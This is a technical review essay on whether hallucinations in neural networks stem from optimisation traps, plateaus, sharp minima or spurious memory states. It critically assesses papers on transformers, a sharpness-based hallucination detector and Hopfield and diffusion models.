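Suppose training starts with a small e and a small negative w. Gradient descent shrinks e towards 0 while pushing w down towards −0.71. If w passes −0.71 first, the bracket changes sign, e starts to grow again, and training reaches a global minimum. If e vanishes first, the gradient vanishes with it and training stops at a bad minimum. Small starting weights nearly always lead to the second outcome because w changes at a rate proportional to its size.

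The paper gives the exact boundary between the two outcomes. Starting from w = −0.5, the network escapes if the absolute value of e starts above about 0.31. From w = −0.1, the threshold is about 1.21. If w starts at zero or above, the network can't escape whatever the starting value of e, because w can never cross zero. Standard initialisation draws weights at random with a typical size of about 0.02, so it leads to the trap with high probability when p + q is greater than 1.

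The earlier paper missed that spurious minima also exist when p + q is less than 1. They lie at e = 0 with w below −0.71, far from where training normally starts, so standard initialisation leads to a global minimum. The network can therefore have spurious minima on both kinds of data, but training normally gets stuck only when p + q is greater than 1.

These results describe gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the two-number network. Makkuva and colleagues also tested the idea on the full one-layer network, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. Training from the standard starting weights ended at the loss of a model that predicts from the overall frequencies alone. Training reached the best loss when it started with all embedding entries at 0.5 and feed-forward weights of 1 and −1.

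When each symbol depended on the symbol two places back, the transformers in *Attention with Markov* predicted only the overall symbol frequencies. This happened with or without tied weights. Adding layers didn't help, but limiting attention to recent symbols did. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, a one-layer network learned the rule when it could look back 40 symbols but failed when it could look back 100. Makkuva and colleagues call the result a bad local minimum, but they have no theorem for this case. The loss could also have stalled temporarily and fallen with more training.

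### Too few tasks

*Spin glass model of in-context learning* (Li, Bai and Huang, 2025) seems at first to find traps in a transformer. It studies in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The transformer has one layer and uses linear attention, which leaves out the usual normalising step. The paper describes it as a spin glass, a physical model of a disordered magnet in which many small magnets, called spins, pull one another in conflicting directions. The network's weights correspond to the spins, and the training loss corresponds to the energy.

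Each prompt contains examples of a hidden rule, y = w·x/√D, where w and x are lists of D numbers. The prompt ends with a new x, and the network has to predict its y. Every prompt has its own w, so the network can't succeed by memorising one rule. When the prompt is long, the prediction is approximately

ŷ = wᵀ(A + wbᵀ/√D)x/√D,

where the matrix A and the vector b come from the trained weights. To be right for every possible w, the network needs A to be the identity matrix and b to be zero. There is only one correct solution.

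Whether training finds the right weights depends on the number of training prompts, which Li and colleagues call task diversity. Each prompt supplies one equation. For D = 10, A and b contain 110 numbers, so 10 prompts leave at least 100 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the fit. In the experiments, training gave the wrong weights with 10 prompts and nearly the right ones with 1,000. For D = 20, A and b contain 420 numbers, and training succeeded with 720 prompts but not with 120.

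Li and colleagues describe the low-diversity case as a landscape with several local minima where learning "gets easily trapped", but their supplementary calculations contradict this. The prediction is linear in the trained weights, so the squared error is convex and has no spurious minima. At low diversity they find many zero eigenvalues, meaning flat directions that connect equally good fits. Their picture of separate valleys comes from 1,000 random points in a 121-dimensional space, which they reduced to two dimensions and interpolated between. They also added a small penalty on large weights for that picture, and a convex loss with such a penalty has exactly one minimum.

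With few tasks, the network fails because the data don't single out the right weights. A better optimiser would not remove this statistical error. Training the query and key matrices (the two parts of the attention calculation) separately, as real transformers do, makes the loss non-convex. In a test with plenty of data, a network trained this way performed about as well as the simplified one, whose loss is convex.

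The paper ends by speculating that hallucination may be related to the solutions of this model, and compares them to spurious states in a memory network, but it doesn't test the idea. The comparison also confuses the loss landscape with the energy landscape, since the spins in this model are weights, not states.

### How a plateau differs from a minimum

A plateau is a period of training in which the loss hardly changes. On a loss curve it can look identical to a minimum, which is a point in parameter space. But a network on a plateau will improve if training continues, while one at a spurious minimum will not improve under plain gradient descent.

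A saddle point can produce a long plateau. If gradient descent on the earlier function x² − y² starts at x = 0 and y = 0.000001 with a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies y by 1.02. After 500 steps, the function has fallen by only 0.0004, and training could appear to have finished. After about 700 steps, it has fallen by 1. Starting ten times closer to the saddle point would lengthen the plateau by about 116 steps.

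The deeper transformers in the Markov experiments behaved much like this. Their loss stalled at the value a model gets by predicting from overall frequencies, and a researcher who stopped training then would have seen the same loss and predictions as in the one-layer models that got stuck.

### Learning facts about people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a plateau in a task much closer to hallucination. They invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current location. They wrote biographies by inserting these details into sentence templates, and trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million non-embedding parameters on these biographies.

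The name always comes before the attribute, so the loss on the attribute's tokens measures how well the model has learned that person's attribute. For each person, the researchers held out some templates for testing, so a model that had only memorised whole sentences would fail the test. They also calculated a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest loss a model can reach if it has learned how common each birthplace or employer is but nothing about individuals.

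Learning had three phases. The model quickly learned the overall frequencies, which brought its loss to the baseline. The loss then stayed there, sometimes for a long time. Finally, the model began to learn which attributes belonged to which people. The pattern held across learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and in recurrent networks, which process text without attention.

Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations for the plateau. The parameters could be at a saddle point, or the model might need to see several biographies of the same person before it has evidence that the attributes are specific to individuals. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which they think favours the second explanation. This is not decisive, because adding people could also weaken the signal about each one and so make a saddle point slower to leave.

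A further experiment showed that the network was changing during the plateau even though its loss was not. The researchers saved one model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each position, at various stages of training. They then trained a second model from scratch with the saved patterns in place of its own. The second model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. When they came from during the plateau, it learned faster with patterns saved later.

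Their explanation is that the model has to attend to the name to recall a birthplace. Until it does, the error signal from a wrong birthplace spreads over irrelevant tokens, and the layers that store facts learn very slowly. Changing the data can speed this up. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, and the model learned more facts overall when it trained on a small group first and then on everyone. Neither change would be likely to help much if the network were at a spurious minimum of a fixed loss, but both improvements make sense if it is slowly building a way to look up names.

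The researchers also tested the model on people who were not in the training data. The best prediction for such a person is the overall frequency of each answer, which is what a model on the plateau gives. The model began giving confident wrong answers about unseen people at the same time as it learned facts about the people in the training data. It was less confident about unseen people than about the people it was trained on, but still far too confident.

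Suppose an overconfident model gives 90% probability to one wrong birthday and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364 dates. Its loss on the true date is about 8.2, compared with 5.9 for a model that treats all dates as equally likely. But people who don't appear in the training data contribute nothing to the training loss, so gradient descent has no signal to correct the mistake.

The confident errors appeared when the model left the plateau and its training loss began to fall, which is the opposite of what we would expect if stuck training caused them. A model still on the plateau would also write false biographies, because sampling picks one date even when the model spreads its probability over many. But it would tend to give different dates on different attempts, and we could tell from its probabilities that it was guessing.

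Further training can also make a model forget. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. It did eventually learn about the new people with longer fine-tuning. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped only partly. The attention patterns stayed stable, and a small network with no attention layers showed the same behaviour, so the damage was probably in the layers that store facts.

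### The loss of full-scale models

Developers of large language models normally stop pretraining after a planned amount of computation. They don't first check that the model has reached a minimum, which would be very hard with billions of parameters. Many also reduce the learning rate towards zero by the final step, so the loss curve tends to level off whether or not a minimum is nearby.

AI companies rarely publish their pretraining losses, but OpenAI's chief scientist did in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss defined at the start, for 13 base models since GPT-3.5. The models were all measured on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training.

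GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76, according to a summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

The decline has also sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss has fallen for Anthropic's models too. Kaplan points out that this measure doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining,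 so that later stage can't have caused the improvement.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as evidence for the title's claim. "Plateauing" here means a stall in progress from one model to the next. The plateaus in the biography experiments happened within a single training run, and a series of final losses can't show whether any run had a plateau.

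The earlier models fell well short of the best possible predictions. A later model reached a loss of 0.76 on the same code, so GPT-4's loss of 0.91 was at least 0.15 above the lowest possible loss. That gap reflects the combined limits of GPT-4's architecture, data and optimisation, so we can't tell how much of it, if any, came from a spurious minimum.

To show that training got stuck, we would need to see the same architecture reach a clearly lower loss on the same data, as it did when Makkuva and colleagues changed the starting weights. OpenAI's 13 models don't provide this evidence, because a new model may have more parameters, more training data or a better training method, and each of these changes the loss landscape. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training data as one possible source of gains. More code could lower the loss on OpenAI's test even if the optimiser worked no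 better. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute.

The sudden acceleration may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research, with plenty of unused computing power available. But gw offers this as the default hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim to have established it. If it is correct, the slow years reflected trouble with OpenAI's training methods, and some of that trouble could have been poor optimisation.

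Loss could fall from one model to the next even if every model ended in a spurious minimum, as long as the newer minima were lower. Safran and Shamir's trapped student networks had very low losses compared with a constant guess, and a large model could likewise be trapped at a low loss. The published figures give no evidence that this happened, but they don't rule it out.

Unfinished learning seems a more plausible form of optimisation error in large models. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that models trained on natural text also go through plateaus on particular tasks, whenever they must first build a new circuit. If the compute budget ran out during a plateau, the model would lack that ability even though its overall loss was still falling. More training would then help, whereas it would not help a model stuck in a spurious minimum. For facts about individuals, though, their experiment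 suggests that a model leaving the plateau would start making confident errors about unfamiliar people as it gained the new knowledge.

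## Sharp minima as a sign of confident errors

A network can fit an answer well in a sharp region of the loss, where a small change to its weights would ruin the fit. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) hypothesizes that errors a model repeats with confidence lie in sharp regions, while well-supported facts lie in flat ones. This could be true even if training did not get stuck in a local minimum, since a global minimum can also be sharp. The paper's detector catches some errors that other detectors miss, but it is much less clear that curvature is the reason it works.

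### Stubborn and transient hallucinations

Liew and colleagues call an error transient if the model gives different answers on different attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays for Kalai. A stubborn hallucination is a wrong answer that the model repeats with high confidence. In one of their examples, Llama-3 names Oracle as the world's first teletext service, when the right answer is Ceefax.

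Stubborn errors are a problem for detectors that rely on disagreement between a model's answers. Semantic entropy, for example, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. If every sample is "Oracle", the entropy is zero, just as it would be if every sample were correct. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, while consistent errors stay as common or become more common. All four types of detector in that study performed poorly on consistent errors.

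Liew and colleagues attribute the difference to how a model learned each answer. Many features support a fact that appears in many contexts, so changing a few weights does little harm. They assume that a stubborn error is something the model memorised from sparse or noisy patterns and that it depends on only a few weights. They place transient errors in "unstable regions" where learning is incomplete.

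The assumption about memorised errors is doubtful in some cases. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies hallucinations separately by knowledge and by certainty.

### From a question to a score

Instead of computing the Hessian, Liew and colleagues use a substitute that they call embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity, or EPGS. It has five steps:

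1. Ask the model a question, such as "Who directed Inception?", and treat its answer as if it were correct. No reference answer is needed.
2. Use a separate program to pick out the named entity in the answer, here "Christopher Nolan", and compute the loss on those tokens only.
3. Compute the gradient g of that loss with respect to the weights in the last transformer block.
4. Add random noise to the embeddings of the question and compute the gradient again. Call it g′.
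5. Combine the two into a score, S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)).

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A high score indicates a likely hallucination.

Noise in the input can stand in for a change in the weights. Suppose the noise shifts the hidden state h entering a linear layer by Δh. If the layer has weights W, changing them by

ΔW = W Δh hᵀ/‖h‖²

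would shift its output by the same amount, because ΔW h = W Δh. Now suppose the gradient was zero to begin with. After a small change ν in the weights, it is about Hν, where H is the Hessian, and its size is at most λ‖ν‖, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. A flat region can therefore produce only a small gradient. The theorem gives no guarantee in the other direction, since a sharp region also produces a small gradient if ν happens to point along a flat direction.

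### How well it detects errors

The main test used three models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) and four datasets. TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions contain factual questions, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems. Liew and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. EPGS had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.97 and beat six other methods in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

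That result depends on how the answers were graded. Each answer was first compared with a reference answer by similarity of meaning. When word overlap was used instead, EPGS came first in only six of the 12 combinations. Either method can also misgrade an answer if the reference is faulty. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked which certificate people often earn after graduating from high school and answers "GED". This counts as an error because the reference is "elementary school education certificate".

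To study stubborn errors, they used the two Llama models and the three factual datasets. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where the answers largely agreed in meaning.

| Model | Dataset | AUROC of EPGS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.622 |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.675 |
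| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.761 |

EPGS leads by about 12 points on SQuAD and by less than three on the other datasets. Even at its best, it rates a correct answer as more likely to be wrong than an incorrect one more than a fifth of the time.

Liew and colleagues also measured curvature directly for 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors from TriviaQA, using Llama-3-8B. They estimated the largest Hessian eigenvalue by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until it lines up with the sharpest direction. On average, the eigenvalue was 2.5 times larger for the errors, and its correlation with the EPGS score was 0.855. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, although it comes from 100 answers by one model.

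### No answer has its own minimum

Because all of a model's answers come from the same parameters, Liew and colleagues must be measuring the curvature of the loss on one answer at a time. The trained parameters aren't a minimum of that loss. A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly 1, so raising the token's score a little further would always lower the loss. Strictly, a "flat fact" is an answer whose loss curves gently at the trained parameters, not one at the bottom of a basin.

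The theorem assumes that the gradient on the original question is zero, which undermines its link to the detector. The detector's score is multiplied by the size of that gradient, so the detector works only because the assumption fails. If the assumption held, every answer would score zero, whether true or false.

The formal definition of a stubborn hallucination causes another difficulty. It requires that small noise in the embeddings barely change the model's output probabilities. If so, the loss on the answer barely changes either, which is hard to square with noise driving the model up the steep sides of a basin. (The experiments select stubborn errors by agreement between samples, so they don't depend on this definition.)

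### Sharpness or lower confidence

An answer can look sharp only because the model gives it a lower probability. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and gives its choice probability p. For the weights of the output layer, whose input is h, the gradient has size √2(1 − p)‖h‖ and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 2p(1 − p)‖h‖², whether or not the chosen token is correct. If p rises from 0.80 to 0.99 while h stays the same, the gradient shrinks 20-fold and the eigenvalue about 16-fold.

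Curvature in earlier layers depends on other factors too, but it also tends to vanish as the model's predictions become more confident. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) shows that under the loss used for language models, the gradient and the Hessian go to zero as the loss does. For image networks, *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives a curvature formula that contains the sum of p(1 − p) over the possible labels, which is smallest when the prediction is confident.

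In their Hessian comparison, Liew and colleagues required only that every answer have a probability above 80%, so differences in confidence could still have a large effect on sharpness. In the two-token example, if the model gave every fact a probability of 97% and every error 92%, that difference alone would make the errors 2.5 times sharper. Confidence could also explain the correlation of 0.855, since the score and the eigenvalue would rise and fall together if both depended on it.

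The stubborn-error test doesn't fully control for confidence either. If its facts and errors were equally consistent, methods based on disagreement would do no better than chance. But one such method, a version of semantic entropy, reached 0.761 on Natural Questions with Llama-3, almost matching EPGS.

Some evidence suggests that the score measures more than confidence. When Liew and colleagues took gradients from the output layer, where the link to confidence is most direct, the AUROC for Llama-2 on the three factual datasets fell to between 0.49 and 0.58, compared with 0.69 to 0.76 for the last transformer block, so the last block seems to add useful information. But they didn't test the size of the original gradient alone or the probability of the named entity alone. Those comparisons would show how much the noise contributes.

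### Noise larger than the question

The theorem concerns small disturbances, but the total size of the noise in the main experiments was about 8 times that of the original embeddings for Llama-2, 14 times for Llama-3 and 47 times for Mistral. An approximation based on curvature at one point reveals little about the effect of such a large change.

Liew and colleagues report that performance varies by less than 2% across noise levels from 0.001 to 1, and conclude that sharpness is a large-scale feature of the landscape. Their figures for Llama-2 on SQuAD don't support this. The AUROC was 0.785 at a noise level of 0.001, 0.738 at 0.01, 0.692 at 0.1 and 0.798 at 1. The best result came with noise about 85 times the size of the embeddings, which must have left almost nothing of the question.

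Liew and colleagues also tried replacing the noise with other disturbances. On TriviaQA with Llama-2, noise gave an AUROC of 0.763, and perturbing the prompt with the sentence "I just drank a coffee." gave 0.760. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, gave 0.761. They take the match with dropout as support for treating input noise as a change in the weights. But the coffee sentence worked about as well, and it hardly amounts to a small change in the weights. All these versions of the score include the gradient on the undisturbed question, so that gradient may account for most of the performance.

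Gradients can help detect hallucinations without any theory of curvature. *Grad Detect* (2026) compares an answer's gradients with the average gradients for correct, incorrect and declined answers, and beats confidence-based methods by 3 to 8 percentage points. *CrossHallu* (2026) finds that gradient features behave differently across models and datasets, which is a reason to be cautious about claiming a universal geometric signature.

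### The debate over flat minima

Liew and colleagues borrow their idea from Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argued in 1997 that neural networks at flat minima generalise better to new data than those at sharp ones. The usual intuition is that the loss surface for new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training surface. A small shift can raise the loss a lot at a sharp minimum but barely changes it at a flat one. Interest revived in 2017, when Nitish Keskar and colleagues linked training on small batches to flatter minima and better generalisation.

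*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that the same function can be flat or sharp depending on how its weights are scaled. Take a network with one ReLU unit, f(x) = a·ReLU(wx), and one data point with input 1 and target 1. The squared error is (aw − 1)², and at any perfect fit the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2(a² + w²). This is 4 when a = w = 1 and about 200 when w = 10 and a = 0.1, although both settings compute the same function. The paper proves that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent that is arbitrarily sharp.

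Granziol replies that rescaling changes gradients just as freely, yet gradient descent still works well because nobody rescales the weights during training. Liew and colleagues make a similar point. They compare answers within one finished model, where the scale of the weights is fixed.

This answers part of the objection, but rescaling can also change which of two answers looks sharper. Suppose one unit like the one above supports a fact and another supports an error, both with a = w = 1. Rescaling only the fact's unit makes the fact 50 times sharper than the error without changing either answer. Llama models don't use ReLU, but their feed-forward layers contain a linear branch that allows the same rescaling. Training may leave the units at scales that make sharpness informative, but experiments would have to show that.

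Other researchers have looked for measures of flatness that rescaling can't change. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all rescaled copies of a network as a single point and defines flatness on the resulting space. But invariance alone doesn't guarantee that a measure tracks generalisation well. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) notes that invariant measures can vary in how well they do this, and *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even invariant sharpness was a poor guide to generalisation when all the models were compared together.

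Sharper models sometimes generalise better. Granziol trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with different penalties on large weights. The strongest penalty raised accuracy on held-out images from 93.5% to 94.1%, while the largest eigenvalue rose from 12.3 to 15.8. The classifier's loss is convex, so it has no separate good and bad valleys. Smaller weights make the predictions less confident, which plausibly explains the extra sharpness.

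Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested cause and effect more directly by training small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113 from 30% of the possible sums. Such models often memorise the training sums first and learn the general rule much later, if at all. Some runs used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the loss both at the current weights and at the worst nearby setting. Across 180 runs, SAM alone produced by far the flattest models, but none of them learned the rule. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, 99% of 200 runs learned it, although their solutions were sharper. Some of those runs also used SAM, which cut the number of passes through the data they needed by up to three-quarters. In this task, flatness helped only when weight decay was already pushing the model towards the rule.

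### Facts that have to be memorised

The hypothesis also depends on factual knowledge generalising. This may be reasonable for the capital of France, but not for a minor politician's birthday, which a model cannot infer from any general pattern. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that rare facts may look as sharp as persistent errors, so that the detector flags them by mistake. They consider this caution acceptable in high-stakes uses.

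*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of the problem in the language model OLMo-2 7B. It builds on earlier findings that the loss on a single memorised item tends to be sharp. The loss on each item is sharp in a different direction, so these directions look flat when the loss is averaged over many items. If 1,000 items each have a curvature of 100 in a direction that no other item uses, the average curvature in each of those directions is only 0.1. In a direction where every item has a curvature of 1, the average is 1.

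When Merullo and colleagues removed weight directions with low average curvature from three layers, the model mostly lost its ability to recite memorised text. It kept 74–86% of its original accuracy on questions it had to answer from memory, and 93–99% when the prompt contained the answer. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on questions about companies' chief executives but barely changed on questions about countries' largest cities. Rare facts therefore seem to depend on the same kind of narrow, specialised weights as memorised text.

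Curvature may therefore reflect how much support an answer had in training rather than whether it is true. A popular misconception appears in many contexts, so if the redundancy argument is right, it should lie in a flat region and EPGS should miss it. Yet EPGS reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70 on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to draw out common misconceptions. Liew and colleagues count this as a success for their theory, but the result makes more sense if EPGS measures something other than support in the training data.

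Some confident errors were never memorised. The models of Zucchet and colleagues gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in their training data. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) reverses the usual roles of memorisation and generalisation. In its account, a model has to memorise arbitrary facts, and hallucination is an "unwanted generalization" of the model's confidence to things that are not facts.

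Loss curvature at a single training example can be a poor guide even to memorisation. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how the loss of image generators curves as the image changes, rather than as the weights change. Average curvature over the training images rose as the models began to copy them. But once copying was heavy, the curvature at an individual image did not predict how often the model reproduced it.

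So far, sharpness has at best been correlated with stubborn errors in a few small models, and differences in confidence could explain some or all of the correlation. To show that sharpness causes these errors, researchers would need to flatten the loss around them without changing the training data, then check whether the errors became rarer. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) presents the first use of SAM in the post-training of language models, so the method is available, but its use there was meant to improve reasoning. Harwani found flat models that never learned to add, which suggests that flattening alone may not be enough.

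## False memories in associative-memory networks

In a memory network, a false answer can literally be a local minimum, but of the energy rather than the loss. The network settles into a spurious state and stays there, as it does with a real memory. Researchers have compared such states with hallucinations since the 1980s, at first those of psychiatric patients. The comparison can be tested in memory networks and some image generators. For language models, it is based mainly on a formula that attention shares with one kind of memory network.

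### Storing patterns with Hebb's rule

The weights of a Hopfield network usually follow a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. For N units and K patterns, it adds up the products that set the weights in the earlier three-unit example:

W_ij = Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ,

where ξ_i^μ is entry i of pattern μ. No unit has a connection to itself. The weight between two units is positive if they have the same sign in most patterns, and negative if they have opposite signs in most.

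During recall, each unit in turn takes the sign of its weighted input, which physicists call its field:

h_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j.

Each flip lowers the energy by 2|h_i|, and recall ends in a state where every unit already has the sign of its field.

A stored pattern is such a state as long as the other patterns don't interfere too much. When the network is in pattern 1, the field on unit i is about Nξ_i^1 plus interference from the other patterns. For random patterns, this interference is typically about √(KN). With K = 0.14N, that is about 0.37N, enough to reverse the field on roughly 0.4% of the units. Each unit that flips adds to the interference on the others, and above a critical number of patterns the errors spread through the whole network.

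Hopfield found in simulations that a network of N units can store roughly 0.15N random patterns. The physicist Daniel Amit and colleagues later derived a limit of about 0.14N, or 140 patterns for 1,000 units. Beyond the limit, nearly all the learned patterns disappear at once and spurious states take their place, according to *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025). The limit comes from Hebb's rule rather than the architecture. Elizabeth Gardner showed in 1988 that the best possible weights could store up to 2N random patterns, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* recounts.

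### A majority vote that nobody stored

Spurious states also appear well below the storage limit. Apart from mirror images, the simplest ones are mixtures of three patterns. For example, a network of eight units can store three patterns, A, B and C, chosen so that each combination of signs across the three occurs at exactly one unit. The majority state gives each unit the sign it has in at least two of the patterns. The last row of the table shows the field on each unit when the network is in this state.

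| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Pattern C | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Majority vote | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| Field | +9 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −9 |

Every unit in the majority state has the same sign as its field, so none flips and the state is stable, although it is not one of the stored patterns. It matches A on six units and differs on two, an overlap of 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2, and it has the same overlap with B and with C. Its energy is −12, compared with −20 for each stored pattern.

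The same thing happens in a large network with random patterns, where the eight combinations of signs are about equally common. The vote differs from A only where B and C both disagree with A. That happens on a quarter of the units, so the overlap is again 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Each pattern then contributes N/2 times its own entry to the field:

h_i ≈ (N/2)(ξ_i^A + ξ_i^B + ξ_i^C).

The sum in brackets can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3. It always has the sign of the majority, so the field keeps every unit in its current state. On three-quarters of the units the field has size N/2, half its size on the units of a stored pattern.

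The mixture also has its own basin of attraction. Suppose a network of 1,000 units stores only these three patterns. The weakest fields are about 500. No weight is larger than 3, so flipping one unit changes a field by at most 6, and flipping 50 changes it by at most 300. That is too little to reverse the field's sign, so the network will correct all 50 units and restore the false memory.

When two patterns are mixed, they cancel on half of the units, so the vote there is a tie. *Multitasking network with fast noise* (2013) notes that in the standard Hopfield network, mixtures of an even number of patterns are saddle points of the energy, while mixtures of an odd number are stable.

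These mixtures soon outnumber the memories. According to *Bistable Gradient Networks in the Thermodynamic Limit*, p patterns produce on the order of 3^p spurious states. The base is 3 because each pattern can be included as it is, included with its signs reversed, or left out. For ten patterns, there are 59,049 combinations, about half of which contain an odd number of patterns.

Until recently, most of the evidence for mixtures came from simulations and non-rigorous calculations. *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (Gayrard, 2025) proves that a large class of mixtures are local minima when N is large and the number of patterns grows no faster than a constant times N/ln N. For large networks, this limit is far below 0.14N, so false memories exist even where recall of the true ones is essentially perfect.

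The class includes unequal mixtures. In one mixture of five patterns, each unit takes the sign of the first two patterns where they agree, and the majority sign of the other three where they don't. The mixture's overlap is then 1/2 with each of the first two patterns and 1/4 with each of the others. Gayrard conjectures that such mixtures account for all the local minima under these conditions.

Memory networks with greater storage capacity still have false memories. Newer networks replace the squared overlaps in Hopfield's energy with higher powers or exponentials, which lets them store far more patterns, up to a number that grows exponentially with N. Gayrard proves that mixtures are local minima in these networks too.

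False memories in a Hopfield network can be recognised. When few patterns are stored, a mixture of them has higher energy than a real memory, and its fields vary from unit to unit, whereas a real memory has a field of about N on every unit. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network* credits Anthony Robins and Simon McCallum with an effective test of this kind, the stability ratio, which they developed in 2004 on networks of 32 units.

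### From psychosis to language models

In 1987, the psychiatrist Ralph Hoffman linked these states to hallucination in the medical sense of perceiving something that isn't there. He overloaded simulated Hopfield networks with memories until they developed stable states that matched none of those memories. He proposed these "parasitic" states as a model for symptoms of schizophrenia such as delusions and hearing voices. The model was a suggestion about brains and did not address text generation.

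Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, explicitly compare false memories with the hallucinations of language models. They describe a hallucination as a confident error by a model that can produce the correct fact in other settings, which is close to what Kim and colleagues call a semantic illusion. To model it, they need a network in which the true memory survives alongside the false one.

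Their network has states made of real numbers, and its energy is

E(x) = −(1/β) log(ε + Σ_μ ReLU(1 − (β/2)‖x − ξ^μ‖²)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the energy finite. Each memory affects the energy only within a distance R = √(2/β), so β controls its reach.

Suppose two memories lie on a line at 0 and 1, each with range R = 0.8. Each lies outside the other's range, so both remain local minima. Their ranges overlap between 0.2 and 0.8, where the sum inside the logarithm peaks at 0.5 and creates a third minimum. A query at 0.22 is closer to the true memory at 0 than to the false one at 0.5, but the network moves it to 0.5. The sum is about 1.22 at the false memory and 1 at each true one, so the false memory has the lowest energy and would be chosen if the network selected the lowest-energy state.

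The more common version of this energy uses an exponential in place of the ReLU, so every memory affects the energy at every point. In such a network, a minimum can form between two memories only if their basins merge, and the original memories then stop being minima. Hoover and colleagues prove that no value of β lets the network keep all its original memories exactly and also create new ones.

They also stored 40 small photographs, which a separate network had compressed into lists of 256 numbers. All 40 remained minima, and many new minima appeared between them. The new ones decompressed into plausible pictures, although many were blurry. Each was the average of a few stored lists, so the apparent creativity came largely from the compression.

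In the new network, two stored memories are enough to create a false one, and the false one can have lower energy than the true ones. These differences from classical spurious memories are more important than the one Hoover and colleagues give, which is that the classical kind start to appear once a network exceeds its capacity. The three-pattern mixture is a classical spurious memory that can appear below capacity.

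The paper makes the comparison with language models in an appendix and describes the similarities as philosophical. It does show that a system can store a fact perfectly and still give a false answer when a query starts in the wrong place. But its experiments include no language model, so they don't test whether one has minima of this kind.

### Spurious states in image generators

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In the doctoral thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Bao Pham uses the theory of memory networks to predict that these models have spurious states, then looks for them.

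The prediction starts from a model that has learned its training images perfectly. The probability of a noisy image is then a sum of bell curves, one centred on each training image. The negative log of this sum has the same form as the energy of a memory network that uses exponentials. The training images are the memories, and the amount of noise determines how much they blur together. If two training images are closer than two standard deviations of the noise, the energy has a single minimum, a spurious state halfway between them.

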